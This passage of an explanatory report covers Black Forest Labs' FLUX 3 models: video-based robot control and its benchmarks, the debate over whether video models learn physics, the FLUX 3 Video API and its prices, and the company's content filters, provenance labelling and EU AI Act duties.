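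The company's interpretation that video and actions draw on the same knowledge is less clear. A network with spare capacity can also learn two unrelated skills, with a similar dip while it adjusts. The company also published no control for the run. If it had trained the model for the same 3,500 steps on video alone, the videos might have improved, so a return to the old level could conceal a small loss. The published chart covers only video quality, not how well the model predicted actions. A more direct test is to compare how much robot data a video model needs with how much other models need.

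### FLUX-mimic and the work at Audi

The Zurich company mimic robotics was one of the first partners with access to FLUX 3. It worked with Black Forest Labs on FLUX-mimic, a video-action model, meaning one that uses video prediction to choose a robot's movements. The method comes from Pai, Achenbach and colleagues (2025), in *mimic-video*, most of whom worked at mimic. It runs in a loop:

1. The robot's cameras supply the latest frames, along with an instruction in words.
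2. FLUX 3 processes the frames as the start of a video and begins to predict what happens next.
3. The program takes the features from intermediate layers of the transformer during this prediction. The robot doesn't need a finished clip.
4. A small separate network, the action decoder, converts the features into a short series of movements.
5. The robot carries out these movements while the system computes the next ones from new camera frames.

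Most of the robot's competence is supposed to come from step 2. The usual alternative is a vision-language-action model, which starts from a network trained on still pictures and text. Such a network may be able to identify a cable, but its training data includes few examples of cables bending, so it has to learn how they bend from robot demonstrations. People record these by steering a robot through the task, which is slow and expensive. Pai and colleagues argue that a model can learn this kind of physical behaviour from video beforehand.

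However, the decoder can only use information it can extract from the features. A video model might predict a falling cup perfectly while its features mix the cup's position, speed and colour in a way that a small network can't separate. Black Forest Labs credits Self-Flow with making the features easier to use.

At Audi, the robots have worked on tasks that are awkward for conventional automation. They sort parts into trays, push electronic control units into tight fixtures, and handle soft parts such as door seals and cables. A rubber seal takes a slightly different shape every time a robot picks it up, so a fixed sequence of movements soon fails. Christoph Schneider of Audi's Production Lab called some of this work "simply impossible with conventional robotics". Schneider, whose company is a partner in the project, gave no figures for speed or errors.

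The robot has to react quickly enough to follow a part that slips or bends. The system's FLUX 3 component takes less than 80 milliseconds on one RTX 5090, a high-end consumer graphics card. The whole system, including cameras, decoder and motors, reacts in 101 milliseconds, which is faster than most people react to something they see.

The Zurich company also says the model needs "a fraction" of the usual demonstrations, according to Robotics 24/7's *mimic robotics introduces FLUX-mimic*. DataNorth reports that a new task can take as little as 30 minutes of robot data, depending on difficulty, while earlier methods needed 30 hours or more.

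The published experiments support a smaller gain. Pai and colleagues found that their method needed up to ten times less data than a vision-language-action model. Black Forest Labs says Self-Flow reached a given success rate in half the training steps. Multiplying the two gains would give a factor of 20 at most, but training steps measure computation, not the number of demonstrations. The 30-minute figure may well be true of an easy task, but it is a best case. It also leaves out the hundreds of thousands of hours of video of objects being handled that FLUX 3 had already processed.

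Black Forest Labs published success rates for FLUX-mimic only as a chart, which shows each model's median over 20 trials. The company reports that FLUX-mimic did best when mimic trained FLUX 3 and the decoder together. It still beat earlier vision-language-action models when FLUX 3 was frozen and only the decoder was trained, whereas those earlier models fail when their main network is frozen. The median doesn't show the worst trials, which matter a great deal in a factory.

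### FLUX 3 Action

In September 2026 Black Forest Labs released a robot model that outsiders could download and test. Black Forest Labs' *FLUX 3 Action* (2026) describes a model with 7 billion parameters, derived from FLUX 3. The transformer predicts the next video frames and the next movements together, about two seconds ahead, without a separate decoder that takes features from the middle of the network. The company calls it a world action model. After general training on images, video and sound, the company trained the model jointly on video and actions, then fine-tuned it for a particular robot arm.

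The main test was RoboLab-120, a set of 120 simulated tasks for a robot arm. Each model attempts every task ten times, according to Le Fil IA's *Black Forest Labs lance FLUX 3 Action* (2026), an AI-written news summary. FLUX 3 Action succeeded in 515 of 1,200 attempts (42.92%).

| Model | Predicts video? | Parameters | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX 3 Action | Yes | 7 billion | 42.92% |
| OASIS WAM | Yes | Undisclosed | 39.0% |
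| Cosmos 3 Nano | Yes | 16 billion | 36.8% |
| π0.5 | No | 3.3 billion | 28.0% |
| DreamZero | Yes | 14 billion | 25.7% |
| Cosmos 3 Edge | Yes | 4 billion | 22.9% |
| GR00T N1.6 | No | 3 billion | 7.2% |

FLUX 3 Action is less than half the size of Cosmos 3 Nano, whose size Nvidia confirms. The 4-billion-parameter model in the table is a separate version called Edge, and Nvidia also makes a 64-billion-parameter version called Super.

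With 1,200 attempts, the standard error of a success rate is at most about 1.4 percentage points. FLUX 3 Action's lead of about six points over Cosmos 3 Nano is therefore hard to explain by chance, but its four-point lead over OASIS WAM is less certain. FLUX 3 Action ranked first but was not reliable, failing in more than half of its attempts.

The top three models in the table all predict video, but so do DreamZero and Cosmos 3 Edge, which both scored below π0.5, a vision-language-action model. DreamZero has 14 billion parameters, more than four times as many as π0.5, and Cosmos 3 Edge is slightly larger than π0.5. Predicting video seems to help a well-trained, fairly large model, but we can't tell from the table how much of the benefit comes from size, training data or fine-tuning instead.

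Le Fil IA also reports that Positronic Robotics tested three models on a real robot arm. The evaluators did not know which model was in control. FLUX 3 Action succeeded in 28 of 30 attempts, Cosmos 3 Nano in 27 and π0.5 in 13. A difference of one success is too small to rank the first two, but both were so far ahead of π0.5 that the result is better evidence for the video-based approach than anything in the simulated ranking.

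Predicting frames as well as movements normally makes a controller slow, so Black Forest Labs distilled a version that needs only one round of noise removal. On an Nvidia B200, a data-centre chip, this version needs about 15 milliseconds of computation for each second of robot motion, compared with 32 for π0.5 and 150 for Cosmos 3 Nano. It succeeded in roughly 38% of attempts, which eliminates most of the lead over Cosmos. The company also tried pairing FLUX 3 Action with a large reasoning model, which planned the task while FLUX controlled the movements. The best combination achieved 54% more successes per dollar.

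The weights come with a non-commercial licence. In November the video company Runway followed with its own robot model. Runway's *Praxis-1* presents the model as a way to turn video pretraining into robot control. The model has 27 billion parameters and allows commercial use, according to Le Fil Robotique's *Le modèle d'action du monde Praxis-1 de Runway pour la robotique* (2026).

### Does a good video model understand physics?

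Black Forest Labs concludes from this work that a model that makes realistic videos "has no choice but to learn contact, motion, weight, cause and effect", because a mistake in any of them looks wrong. If so, a model that renders the world well must have learned how the world works.

But many physical mistakes don't look wrong. A ball dropped from one metre lands after about 0.45 seconds, or 11 frames at 24 frames per second. If gravity were a fifth weaker, it would land about one frame later, and hardly any viewer would notice. Training doesn't automatically correct such errors either. The flow matching loss averages over the whole clip, so a single domino that wrongly stays upright may add less to the loss than slight errors across the wall behind it. A larger model trained for longer can reduce these small errors too, but not necessarily by learning a general rule.

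Motamed, Culp and colleagues (2025), researchers at Google DeepMind and Sofia University, tested this question directly in *Do generative video models understand physical principles?* They also set out the arguments on each side. Supporters argue that a model can't predict the next frame without some grasp of gravity, collisions and liquids, much as language models acquired wide abilities by predicting the next word. Sceptics reply that a video model never intervenes in the world, as a child does by pushing a tower to see whether it falls, so it has trouble telling causes from coincidences. They add that it can do well by reproducing common patterns from its training videos.

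The researchers filmed 66 physical experiments from three angles, twice each. In one, a rubber duck stands in the middle of a row of dominoes, so the second half should stay up. In others, a kettlebell or a sheet of paper drops onto a pillow. A video model receives the first three seconds, or only the last frame of that clip, and has to generate the next five seconds. The researchers included unusual scenes like the duck so that a model can't solve them by remembering typical videos of dominoes.

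The Physics-IQ score measures how closely the generated clip matches the real one. One part compares where things moved, by dividing the area where both clips show movement by the area where either does. If each clip has movement in 100 pixels and 50 of them overlap, the result is 50/150, or one third. Other parts compare the timing and amount of movement and the colour values. Because two real takes of the same experiment never match exactly, the researchers set the agreement between real takes at 100%.

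The best of the eight model versions scored 29.5%. Physical accuracy was unrelated to how realistic the clips looked, which contradicts the claim that realism requires understanding, at least for models of that period. The tested models included early versions of Sora and Runway, which are far behind the video models of late 2026. Even these early models could get some experiments right, and Motamed and colleagues expected rapid progress.

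The test itself had faults. *Physics-IQ Verified* (Rädsch, Asano and colleagues, 2026), whose team includes two of the original researchers, found possible measurement errors in 57.6% of the test's samples. Some written descriptions contradicted the video, and some recordings contained chance movements that no model could have predicted. The team corrected these and changed the scoring so that each experiment counted equally. When it ran six newer models on the old and new versions, the rankings agreed only moderately (a Kendall's tau of 0.46, where 1 means the same order), which corresponds to about four of the 15 pairs of models changing places. FLUX 3 was not one of the six. A small lead on the original test is therefore weak evidence that a model knows more physics, although the faults are no reason to think that the early models did well.

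*PhyWorldBench* (Gu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well text-to-video models follow physical laws, from simple motion to more complex cases. It also described accurate simulation as "a critical and unresolved challenge".

The best evidence against the sceptics comes from robots, because a robot drops things when its controller predicts contact or weight wrongly. *Causal World Modeling for Robot Control* (2026) presents LingBot-VA, a model trained on ordinary videos and robot actions, which needed less data for new tasks and coped well with unfamiliar arrangements of objects. Its training also addresses part of the sceptics' objection, because robot recordings include the command as well as the result, so the model can learn what an intervention causes. FLUX 3 Action has the same advantage because it was trained jointly on video and actions, but most of the video used to train FLUX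 3 shows only results.

The frozen version of FLUX-mimic is the most informative experiment about FLUX 3. The decoder is small and FLUX 3 doesn't change, so much of the information about where objects are and how they will move must already be in the video model's features. Fine-tuned models such as FLUX 3 Action are harder to interpret because they could have learned the relevant physics from the robot data. But the frozen experiment covers grasping and assembly, and FLUX 3 had trained on an enormous amount of such footage, so the experiment doesn't show how the model would handle the duck among the dominoes.

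Black Forest Labs also points to robots that miss a grasp, correct themselves and try again. It argues that these recoveries must come from knowledge of the world because nobody demonstrated them. But the robots may just be starting over. The system gets new camera pictures many times a second, and after a failed grasp they show an open hand near an object, as they do at the start of an ordinary attempt. Repeating the attempt requires little knowledge of physics. A recovery that depended on why the first grasp had failed, such as gripping a part more firmly after it slipped, would be more convincing.

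Robots may not need video prediction for much of this work. *ImageWAM* describes a controller that uses features from an image-editing model, which has learned to turn one picture into another but not to generate the movement in between. It succeeded in 84.5% of attempts on real robots, compared with 79.0% for FastWAM, a similar controller that uses a video model. In a simulated test with changed camera positions, instructions and layouts, the versions with FLUX.2 averaged 83% and 85%, while versions with two other image editors averaged roughly 72%. If features from a still-image model like FLUX.2 can guide a robot this well, success at moving objects is weak evidence that a model has learned physics from video. Much of what FLUX-mimic and FLUX 3 Action can do may come from recognising objects and knowing where they should end up.

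## August 2026: what FLUX 3 Video generates, how it is used and what it costs

Black Forest Labs opened FLUX 3 Video to everyone on 4 August 2026, twelve days after announcing FLUX 3. The company described it as generally available in the release post but as a preview in its *Release Notes* (2026). People could try it in the Playground, the company's website for testing its models, or use it through the API. Several firms that sell access to other developers' models also offered it.

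"Preview" was a fair description, because the company changed one of the limits within two weeks. Developers also couldn't stay on the launch version, because the API's version setting accepts only "latest". The same request could therefore produce a different clip after an update.

### Starting from text, images or an existing clip

According to *Video*, Black Forest Labs' documentation page for the launch, a new clip can start in three ways. Text-to-video needs only a prompt, which can be as short as "a fox running through dawn mist". The model chooses the framing, movement, light and sound the prompt leaves open.

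Image-to-video adds one to ten keyframes, which are images fixed to particular moments in the clip. A single image becomes the opening frame. With two, the first opens the clip and the second ends it. With three or more, the user can set a time in seconds for each image. The model generates the movement between keyframes.

Black Forest Labs hasn't published how the model handles keyframes. A common method is to keep the keyframes' tokens free of noise while the rest of the clip starts as noise, so attention can carry information from the keyframes to the other frames. Self-Flow would prepare the model well for this, since it trains on samples in which some tokens are noisier than others.

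*How to use FLUX 3*, a guide from fal, one of the resellers, warns against generating the first and last frames separately. Two pictures of the same man generated separately will have slightly different faces and rooms, and the video model then has to turn one into the other during the clip. fal instead generates the first picture and uses an image editor to change it into the last one.

For video continuation, the user uploads an MP4 clip and describes what should happen next. The model then continues the movement, camera work, speech and background sound.

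Sources differ on how long the uploaded clip can be. Black Forest Labs' release post gives a limit of four seconds of video and audio, but its documentation uses five-second clips as examples, and fal accepts files of up to 15 seconds and 50 megabytes. The four seconds are probably the part of the clip that the model uses, since fal explains that the model works from the last few seconds of the upload. The prompt therefore has to describe a character again if she left the picture early in a 15-second clip.

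Users can extend a clip repeatedly to get past 20 seconds. Each extension is based on only a few seconds of the previous one, so a face or a room may gradually change. Keyframes can't correct this because the API doesn't allow them in a continuation, according to documentation from Vercel, a web-hosting company that resells the model.

### Several shots, speech and lettering

A single clip can contain several shots. The user marks the cuts in the prompt, and there is no separate setting for them. One ten-second example in the documentation describes a desert highway from the air, then the driver's face, then the car shrinking into the heat haze. The prompt has the words "HARD CUT" between the shots and one piece of music throughout. The reseller Runware's *FLUX 3 Video* recommends a longer clip for three shots, 12 to 18 seconds.

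Keeping a person recognisable across a cut takes some care. fal notes that Black Forest Labs' own prompt format repeats a character's description word for word in every shot. This suggests the model relies partly on the text to rebuild the person from a new angle. The model may also add unrequested cuts, so fal's prompts for unbroken shots include an instruction not to cut.

For dialogue, the user puts a line in quotation marks and the character speaks it with matching lip movements. At an ordinary speaking speed, 20 seconds fits about 50 words. Black Forest Labs names 13 languages, including English in several dialects, Chinese, Spanish, Hindi and Punjabi, and says there are more. The Decoder's *Black Forest Labs makes FLUX 3 Video generally available* puts the number at more than 14. The company hasn't published error rates for any language, so a good English clip is little evidence of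 how natural Punjabi speech will sound.

Video models sometimes also show a spoken line as a subtitle, so fal ends its dialogue prompts with an instruction to leave out subtitles and other on-screen text. FLUX 3 Video also generates sound effects and background noise. fal expects better results from sounds with a visible source, such as oars in water, than from abstract cues such as a held breath or a very low note.

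Users can also ask for text in the scene, such as a shop sign, a title or a caption. This is harder in video than in a still image because the letters have to keep their shape while the camera or the sign moves. According to the documentation, the text is legible and stays stable. Black Forest Labs stresses that the model isn't limited to a cinematic look, and Runware's examples include a watercolour sailboat, a clay baker kneading dough and an animated festival logo.

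### Length, shape and resolution

A clip can last any whole number of seconds from 5 to 20, or the user can let the model set the length. On 17 August, Black Forest Labs lowered the maximum for continuation to 15 seconds without giving a reason. The video runs at 24 frames per second, and sound is on by default.

Users can choose among seven aspect ratios or leave the choice to the model. Runware lists the exact sizes in pixels. The two upright formats, 3:4 and 9:16, are the 4:3 and 16:9 sizes with width and height swapped:

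| Aspect ratio | Full HD | HD |
|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 1440 × 1440 | 960 × 960 |
| 4:3 (or 3:4 upright) | 1632 × 1216 | 1088 × 800 |
| 16:9 (or 9:16 upright) | 1920 × 1088 | 1280 × 704 |
| 2:1 | 2016 × 1024 | 1344 × 672 |
| 21:9 | 2176 × 928 | 1440 × 608 |

All seven HD formats have about 0.9 million pixels per frame, so they should need similar amounts of computation, and they cost the same. The 16:9 sizes differ slightly from the standard 1280 × 720 and 1920 × 1080 because width and height must be multiples of 32. An editor can crop eight rows from a Full HD clip to get the standard size, but an HD clip is 16 rows short and needs slight enlargement or a thin border.

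FLUX 3 Video always generates clips in HD. For Full HD, a separate network called an upsampler then enlarges the clip, as Black Forest Labs explains in a later version of the documentation. The release post also describes "Full HD output via upscaling". Some press reports wrongly described the Full HD output as native, meaning that the model generates every frame at that size. IT之家, a Chinese technology news site, promised "native 1080p" in the headline of *FLUX 3视频AI生成模型上线* (2026).

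A Full HD frame has 2.3 times as many pixels as an HD frame, and the upsampler has to fill in the extra detail. This can sharpen edges and enrich texture, but it doesn't change what happens in the video, so a cup that passes through a table in the HD version will also do so in Full HD.

### From request to finished file

The documentation includes an example in which a seed grows into a tree. A developer's program would handle it like this:

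1. The program sends a request to the API. It contains the mode (image-to-video), the prompt "a seed grows into a tree through the seasons", a length of 10 seconds and three images with their times. The seed appears at 0 seconds, the sapling at 4.5 and the tree at 10. The request doesn't mention resolution, aspect ratio or sound, so the API uses HD, an automatic shape and sound.
2. The API replies with an identifier for the job and a web address where the program can check on it.
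3. The model generates the clip. It has 108 frames to get from the seed to the sapling and another 132 to get to the tree. The prompt mentions the seasons, so it also has to fit in changes of light and weather that the three pictures may not show.
4. The program checks the address every two seconds, which programmers call polling.
5. When the clip is finished, the status changes to "Ready", and the reply includes a link to an MP4 file and the cost in credits. The status can also report an error or that a safety filter has blocked the request or the clip.
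6. The program downloads the file. It should do so promptly, because the link expires after about two hours, according to Cloudflare's *FLUX 3 Video*.

Polling is useful because a clip can take minutes, too long for a program to keep one connection open. Runware lists 2 minutes 36 seconds for one draft, the fast kind of clip. Vercel's software waits up to ten minutes for a clip by default.

The details vary between resellers. On fal, a keyframe's position is a frame number, so the sapling would be at frame 108 and the tree at 240. fal advises against placing an image at the very end, where the tree is in this example, because the clip would stop as soon as it reached the final composition. The request would also fail if the user later shortened the clip without moving the image. On Black Forest Labs' own API, a user can also supply images without times, and the service spaces them evenly.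 Runware explains that with three or more such images, the user has to set the clip's length.

### Prompt rewriting

According to Runware, the service interprets and expands every prompt before passing it to the generator, keeping the user's explicit choices and filling in the rest. For the fox in the mist, it might add the camera height, the colour of the light and the sound of paws on wet grass.

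This makes short prompts workable, but the additions can be wrong. Runware's examples are golden evening light in a scene that should have been overcast and music that nobody requested. It recommends correcting only the mistake in the next attempt and leaving the rest of the prompt unchanged. If a prompt doesn't mention the camera, the camera usually drifts slightly, so a user who wants a static shot has to ask for one.

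Runware accepts prompts of up to 10,000 characters but finds that details start to disappear after a few hundred words. A prompt with five to ten clear events works better than one with 40 adjectives. According to fal, Black Forest Labs also warns that overfilled prompts can make movement less coherent.

fal divides the prompt into time ranges when an action has to happen at a particular moment. In its example of a jet taking off from an aircraft carrier, the plane rolls onto the catapult during the first 3.5 seconds, launches between 3.5 and 7 seconds, and climbs until 10. These recommendations come from companies that sell the service and are based on experience rather than published tests, but users can try them cheaply. On 7 August, Black Forest Labs also released instructions that help coding agents such as Claude Code write prompts and submit requests.

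### Real-time grounding

In the release post, Black Forest Labs wrote that FLUX 3 Video combines knowledge from training with "real-time grounding", and recommended the model for documentaries and short educational clips. The post doesn't explain "real-time grounding", but the company used similar words in December 2025 to describe FLUX.2 Max, an image model that can search the web before making a picture. The company's examples for that model included yesterday's football scores and the current weather in any city.

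FLUX 3 Video probably does something similar while it expands the prompt. If so, someone who asks for a short film about last night's storm could get one that shows the right town and kind of damage, even though the storm is too recent to be in the training data.

The launch documentation doesn't describe a setting that turns grounding on or off, or mention a list of the web pages used to make a clip. A documentary maker would have to check every fact independently. The model may find the correct information and still draw it wrongly, such as by putting a bridge on the wrong side of a town. Black Forest Labs has published no test of factual accuracy.

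### Draft mode

Draft mode produces a quick, cheap version of a clip, which the user can later render at full quality. Both versions should show the same people and objects, with the same composition and motion.

Running the same prompt twice normally gives different clips, because each generation starts from new random numbers. A single number called the seed determines them, so a program that keeps the seed can start from the same random numbers again. A draft comes with an encrypted file that fixes the seed, the prompt, the mode and any images or video the user supplied. Black Forest Labs also writes that the final version reuses the draft's "prompt plan", which suggests that the service doesn't rewrite the prompt again. A second rewrite could change the scene even with the same seed.

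Black Forest Labs hasn't explained why drafts are faster. Runware describes them as low-resolution, but Black Forest Labs says they are always in HD, so they may be faster because they use fewer rounds of noise removal. The early rounds settle the layout, so a video made in fewer rounds can closely resemble one made in more rounds from the same noise, differing mainly in detail.

Nobody has published a measurement of how closely the final clips match their drafts. Runware's guide shows a draft next to a finished clip of a leather craftsman, but the two were rendered separately from the same prompt, so they don't demonstrate the feature.

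The final step doesn't accept a new prompt. fal describes the draft as "the render, at lower quality". A user who likes everything except the colour of a coat has to change the prompt and make a new draft, which may differ in other ways too.

Runware warns that the link to the draft's file expires after about two hours, while fal says users can make drafts on Monday and finish the best one on Wednesday. Vercel's instructions mostly explain the difference, since a developer who downloads the file before the link expires can send it back later. Draft mode isn't available for FLUX 3 Max, a later version, according to the model-sharing site Civitai.

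### What a clip costs

Black Forest Labs charges for each second of finished video. The Decoder reported the launch prices, which include sound:

| | Draft (HD) | HD | Full HD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text or images, per second | $0.06 | $0.17 | $0.29 |
| Continuation, per second | $0.12 | $0.41 | $0.53 |
| 10 seconds from text or images | $0.60 | $1.70 | $2.90 |
| 10 seconds of continuation | $1.20 | $4.10 | $5.30 |
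| 20 seconds from text or images | $1.20 | $3.40 | $5.80 |

The API's prices are in credits, each worth one cent, according to Black Forest Labs' *Overview*. The ten-second clip of the growing tree would therefore cost 170 credits.

Full HD costs $0.12 more per second than HD, both for new clips and for continuation. This fits the company's description of Full HD as the same generation followed by a separate upscaling step.

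Continuing a clip in HD costs 2.4 times as much as generating a new one. Black Forest Labs doesn't explain the difference, but the model has to process the end of the old clip as well as the new footage. With four seconds of old video and ten of new, attention would need about twice as many comparisons (14² against 10²), which may account for part of the higher price.

A minute of HD video costs $10.20 when generated as three separate 20-second clips, but $19.80 if the user generates the first 20 seconds from text and extends them by 15, 15 and 10 seconds. The cheaper method works for scenes that can begin with a cut.

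Turning a draft into a final video is charged separately. fal lists this step, *Flux 3 Draft Enhance*, at $0.29 per second in Full HD, the same as an ordinary Full HD clip. Five ten-second drafts cost $3.00 and the final version $2.90, for a total of $5.90, compared with $14.50 for five attempts directly in Full HD. Drafts save money from the second attempt onwards, but a user who is happy with the first one pays $3.50 instead of $2.90.

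Black Forest Labs' API can also render the final version in HD. If that costs the usual $0.17 per second, the total for the same job falls to $4.70. The company seems to charge its usual rates here, since its *What is FLUX 3?* (2026) tells users to make drafts freely and "only pay full price for the shot you keep".

Continuation is an exception on fal because making a draft first saves money even for a user who needs only one attempt. The final step costs $0.29 per second whether the draft was a new clip or an extension. A Full HD extension therefore costs $0.41 per second with a draft ($0.12 for the draft and $0.29 for the final version), compared with $0.53 per second when ordered directly. The saving on ten seconds is $1.20.

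The launch prices appear not to have changed. When Black Forest Labs added 2K and 4K output on 10 September, it listed the new prices "in addition to the existing" rates for HD and Full HD. Vercel's lowest price in the autumn was still $0.06 per second.

### What the company postponed

Black Forest Labs' plan in July was to release "video generation and editing first", before images and robot control. In August it released most of the generation features on schedule, including sound, keyframes and dialogue in several languages. It also released draft mode, which the July release notes hadn't mentioned. It had not yet released editing, and said only that it would be available soon.

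Black Forest Labs also postponed generation from references, promising in August to add combinations of image, video and audio references in a later release. A keyframe has to appear as a frame in the clip, while a reference shows the model what a person or object looks like so that it can put them in a new place or pose. A reference clip could also show the model a way of moving, and a recording could give it a voice to reproduce.

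The feature names made this easy to miss. In July the company had advertised clips made "from text, images, or a reference clip", and the API calls continuation "v2v", short for video-to-video. In other products that term often means restyling an existing clip, but at launch FLUX 3 Video could only continue existing clips, not restyle them. Vercel's page still advertised generation from a "visual reference" in the autumn, although according to its developer instructions the model has no input for reference images and the software ignores any it receives.

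FLUX.2 already accepted reference images, so users had a partial workaround. They could have it place a character in a new setting, then give the resulting picture to FLUX 3 Video as the opening frame. FLUX 3 Video would then have only one view of the character, and if she turned around, it would have to invent details the picture didn't show, such as the back of her coat.

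## August 2026: safety testing, content filters and labelling

FLUX 3 Video can animate any photograph, including one of a classmate or a head of government, and give the person in it lines to speak. People could use the model to make sexual videos of real people without their consent (non-consensual intimate imagery, or NCII), child sexual abuse material, impersonations and false news footage.

Native audio makes impersonation easier because FLUX 3 Video can fake a politician's statement, including the voice and lip movements, in one request. At launch it couldn't copy a voice from a separate recording, but video continuation continues both the speech and the movement in an uploaded clip, so a user can start with a real person's face and voice.

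People have already misused other generators in these ways. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that tracks down child abuse material online, found 3,440 AI-generated abuse videos in 2025, up from 13 in 2024. In October 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, asked OpenAI's Sora 2 for videos supporting 20 false claims and got them for 16. Around the New Year, so many X users used Grok to undress women in ordinary photographs that regulators in several countries opened investigations.

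### The evaluation with Cinder

In the release post, Black Forest Labs wrote that it applies "multiple layers of mitigation before, during, and after release". It also evaluated the model before release with Cinder, a content moderation company, "across the full range of supported modalities". The tests covered non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII), child abuse material and other risks that the post doesn't name. Black Forest Labs published neither the results nor the number of prompts, so outsiders can't tell how often the model produced prohibited material.

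Black Forest Labs' *Capable, Open, and Safe* (2026), a February post about its image models, describes such layers. The company removes pornography and known abuse material from the training data, then fine-tunes the model in several rounds to suppress certain concepts. On its own servers, it adds filters and data about a picture's origin. After release, it looks for misuse, sends takedown requests and may ban users. FLUX 3 Video presumably has similar layers, but the August post doesn't list them.

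The company was more open about FLUX.2. Cinder tested the five open-weight versions and several competitors with about 3,800 prompts, and human reviewers classified the pictures. Black Forest Labs reported that its models had over ten times fewer vulnerabilities than other popular open-weight models, and that fine-tuning had reduced them by 77% to 98%. However, it gave only these relative figures, not the number of vulnerabilities. A 77% reduction would still leave almost a quarter of the original ones.

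A test that finds no prohibited material is stronger evidence of safety when it uses more prompts. If none of n prompts produces prohibited material, testers can be 95% confident that the true failure rate for similar prompts is below about 3/n. That limit is about 3% for 100 prompts and 0.08% for 3,800. Video also takes more work to check than a still image, because a clip has hundreds of frames and a soundtrack, and prohibited material may appear only after a harmless start.

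It is also unclear which version of FLUX 3 Video the evaluation covered. In July Black Forest Labs promised "rigorous safety-testing" during early access. Early access for video lasted twelve days, and the model improved during that time. Cinder had tested early, intermediate and final versions of FLUX.2. The API always runs the latest version, so an evaluation from before August may not apply to later updates.

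OpenAI published more about Sora 2. Its September 2025 system card, a report on a model's risks and safeguards, listed the share of unsafe content that the safeguards blocked in each category, from about 95% to more than 99%. OpenAI evaluated its own product, but the figures still show which categories had the weakest safeguards. Other rivals publish usage rules. Luma AI's *Content Policy*, for example, bans NCII and deepfakes made without consent, but a ban doesn't show how often the model produces them.

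### Filters on requests and finished clips

The API checks content before and after generation. If the filter flags the prompt or an uploaded image, the job ends with the status "Request Moderated". If it flags the finished video, the status is "Content Moderated" and the user doesn't receive the clip.

The second check is necessary because a harmless prompt can produce a harmful clip. It uses more computation than the first because the clip must be generated before it can be checked. In *Why is my prompt getting moderated?*, Black Forest Labs promises not to charge for requests that the first check blocks, but makes no such promise for the second.

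Developers can adjust the filters with a setting called safety_tolerance. For FLUX 3 Video it runs from 0, the strictest, to 4, and the default is 2. The company hasn't explained how its filters work. Typically, a separate network scores content for something like nudity or violence, and the service blocks anything that scores above a threshold. A stricter threshold blocks more harmful clips but also more harmless ones, such as a surgical training film.

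Black Forest Labs' general API documentation has a scale from 0 to 6. If the numbers mean the same thing for video, FLUX 3 Video lacks the two most permissive levels. The company doesn't say what each level allows, or which material it blocks regardless of level.

The reseller fal offers the same setting, including for the step that turns a draft into a final video, so the service probably checks the content again then.

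In February the company listed sexual content, hate, violence, gore and self-harm among the categories its hosted filters screen for. Impersonation is much harder to filter. A network can recognise a naked body, but a photograph doesn't show whether the person in it agreed to appear in a video. Filters also can't detect whether a user will present a clip of a burning bridge as fiction or as news. The company relies mainly on rules for these cases.

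### Rules on real people

Black Forest Labs revised its *Usage Policy* (2026) on the day of the release. The policy bans sexual, degrading, defamatory or misleading depictions of real people unless they have given "verified, documented, and informed consent". It bans abuse material and any harmful depiction of minors outright. Users may not make content for political campaigning or to mislead voters. They must add a disclosure to realistic footage of invented events if it would probably deceive a reasonable viewer.

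Black Forest Labs' contract for customers in the EU is stricter. Its *EU Developer Terms of Service* (2026) requires developers to have documented consent for any upload or output that contains or realistically simulates a person's name, likeness or voice. It also bars them from uploading images or videos of anyone under 18. Read literally, these terms prevent a parent from animating a photograph of her own child through an EU developer's app, and require a satirist to get a politician's consent before depicting them realistically.

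Black Forest Labs' *EU API Service Terms* (2026) leave much of the enforcement to developers, who must screen what their users submit and impose rules at least as strict as the usage policy. The company accepts no obligation to screen content in advance, although its API does so. These terms deter a business with a contract and a reputation more than they deter an anonymous user who plans to post one clip and disappear.

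### Signed records and watermarks

Black Forest Labs embeds Content Credentials in images and videos from its FLUX models, according to its help page *C2PA and Content Credentials in FLUX outputs* (12 August 2026). Content Credentials are signed records of a file's origin, which can help viewers tell that AI made a clip. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry standards body, defines the format.

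The help page is less clear about video further down. Its list of services that attach credentials mentions only images, and the two file formats it names, JPEG and PNG, are for still pictures. FLUX 3 Video's clips probably carry credentials, but anyone who depends on them would need to check an original file with a tool such as Content Credentials Verify.

The process works like this:

1. When a result is finished, the company's server calculates a hash from its pixels. The hash is a 256-bit number that serves as a fingerprint, and changing even one pixel produces a completely different number.
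2. The server puts the hash into a record with the model's name and version, the time, and a statement that AI made the content.
3. It signs the record with a secret key and embeds it in the file.
4. A checking tool later recalculates the hash and uses the company's public certificate to verify the signature.

If someone changes the record, its signature is no longer valid, and if they move it to another clip, the hash doesn't match. The record doesn't include the prompt or the user's identity, so a victim could learn from it which company's model made a clip, but not who requested it.

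Ordinary handling can destroy this evidence. When a social network converts an upload to a smaller file, it decodes and recompresses the frames, which slightly alters many of the pixels, so the old hash no longer matches. Some platforms also remove the record. Even cropping the eight spare rows from a Full HD clip breaks the match. A clip without credentials may therefore be real footage or an AI video that has lost its record.

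An invisible watermark is more durable because it is part of the picture. Software makes tiny changes to many pixels in a pattern that a detector can recognise and use to find the original record. The pattern can survive moderate compression, but heavy compression or editing may destroy it. Black Forest Labs describes the watermark as optional and doesn't say whether FLUX 3 Video's clips have one.

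The help page doesn't mention an audio watermark, either. OpenAI puts an inaudible one in supported audio. Audio watermarks matter for a model that generates speech, because someone can extract the audio of a fake statement from a video and circulate it as a real recording.

When the model continues an existing video, the label may also not show where the real footage ends. In the documentation's examples, a continued clip begins with the original footage, so one file can contain five real seconds followed by ten generated ones. C2PA's *Use of Content Credentials to Identify Synthetic and Non Synthetic Content* (2026) describes how a record can mark which part of a video AI changed, but Black Forest Labs doesn't list such a marking among the contents of its own records.

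### Duties under the EU AI Act

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of systems that generate images, video, sound or text to mark the output in a machine-readable form. An amendment known as the Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026 according to the law firm Cooley, gave some providers more time. According to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026), systems on the market before 2 August had until 2 December to comply, while newer ones had to comply from 2 August.

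FLUX 3 Video became generally available on 4 August, two days too late for the extension. Black Forest Labs could have argued that early access in July put the system on the market, since the Act's definition includes products that a company supplies free in the course of business. The argument no longer matters for new clips, because the later deadline has also passed.

| Duty | Who has to comply | Applies from |
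|---|---|---|
| Copyright policy and public summary of training data | Developers of new general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 |
| Machine-readable marking of AI content | Providers of generators | 2 August 2026, or 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market |
| Visible labelling of deepfakes | Deployers | 2 August 2026 |
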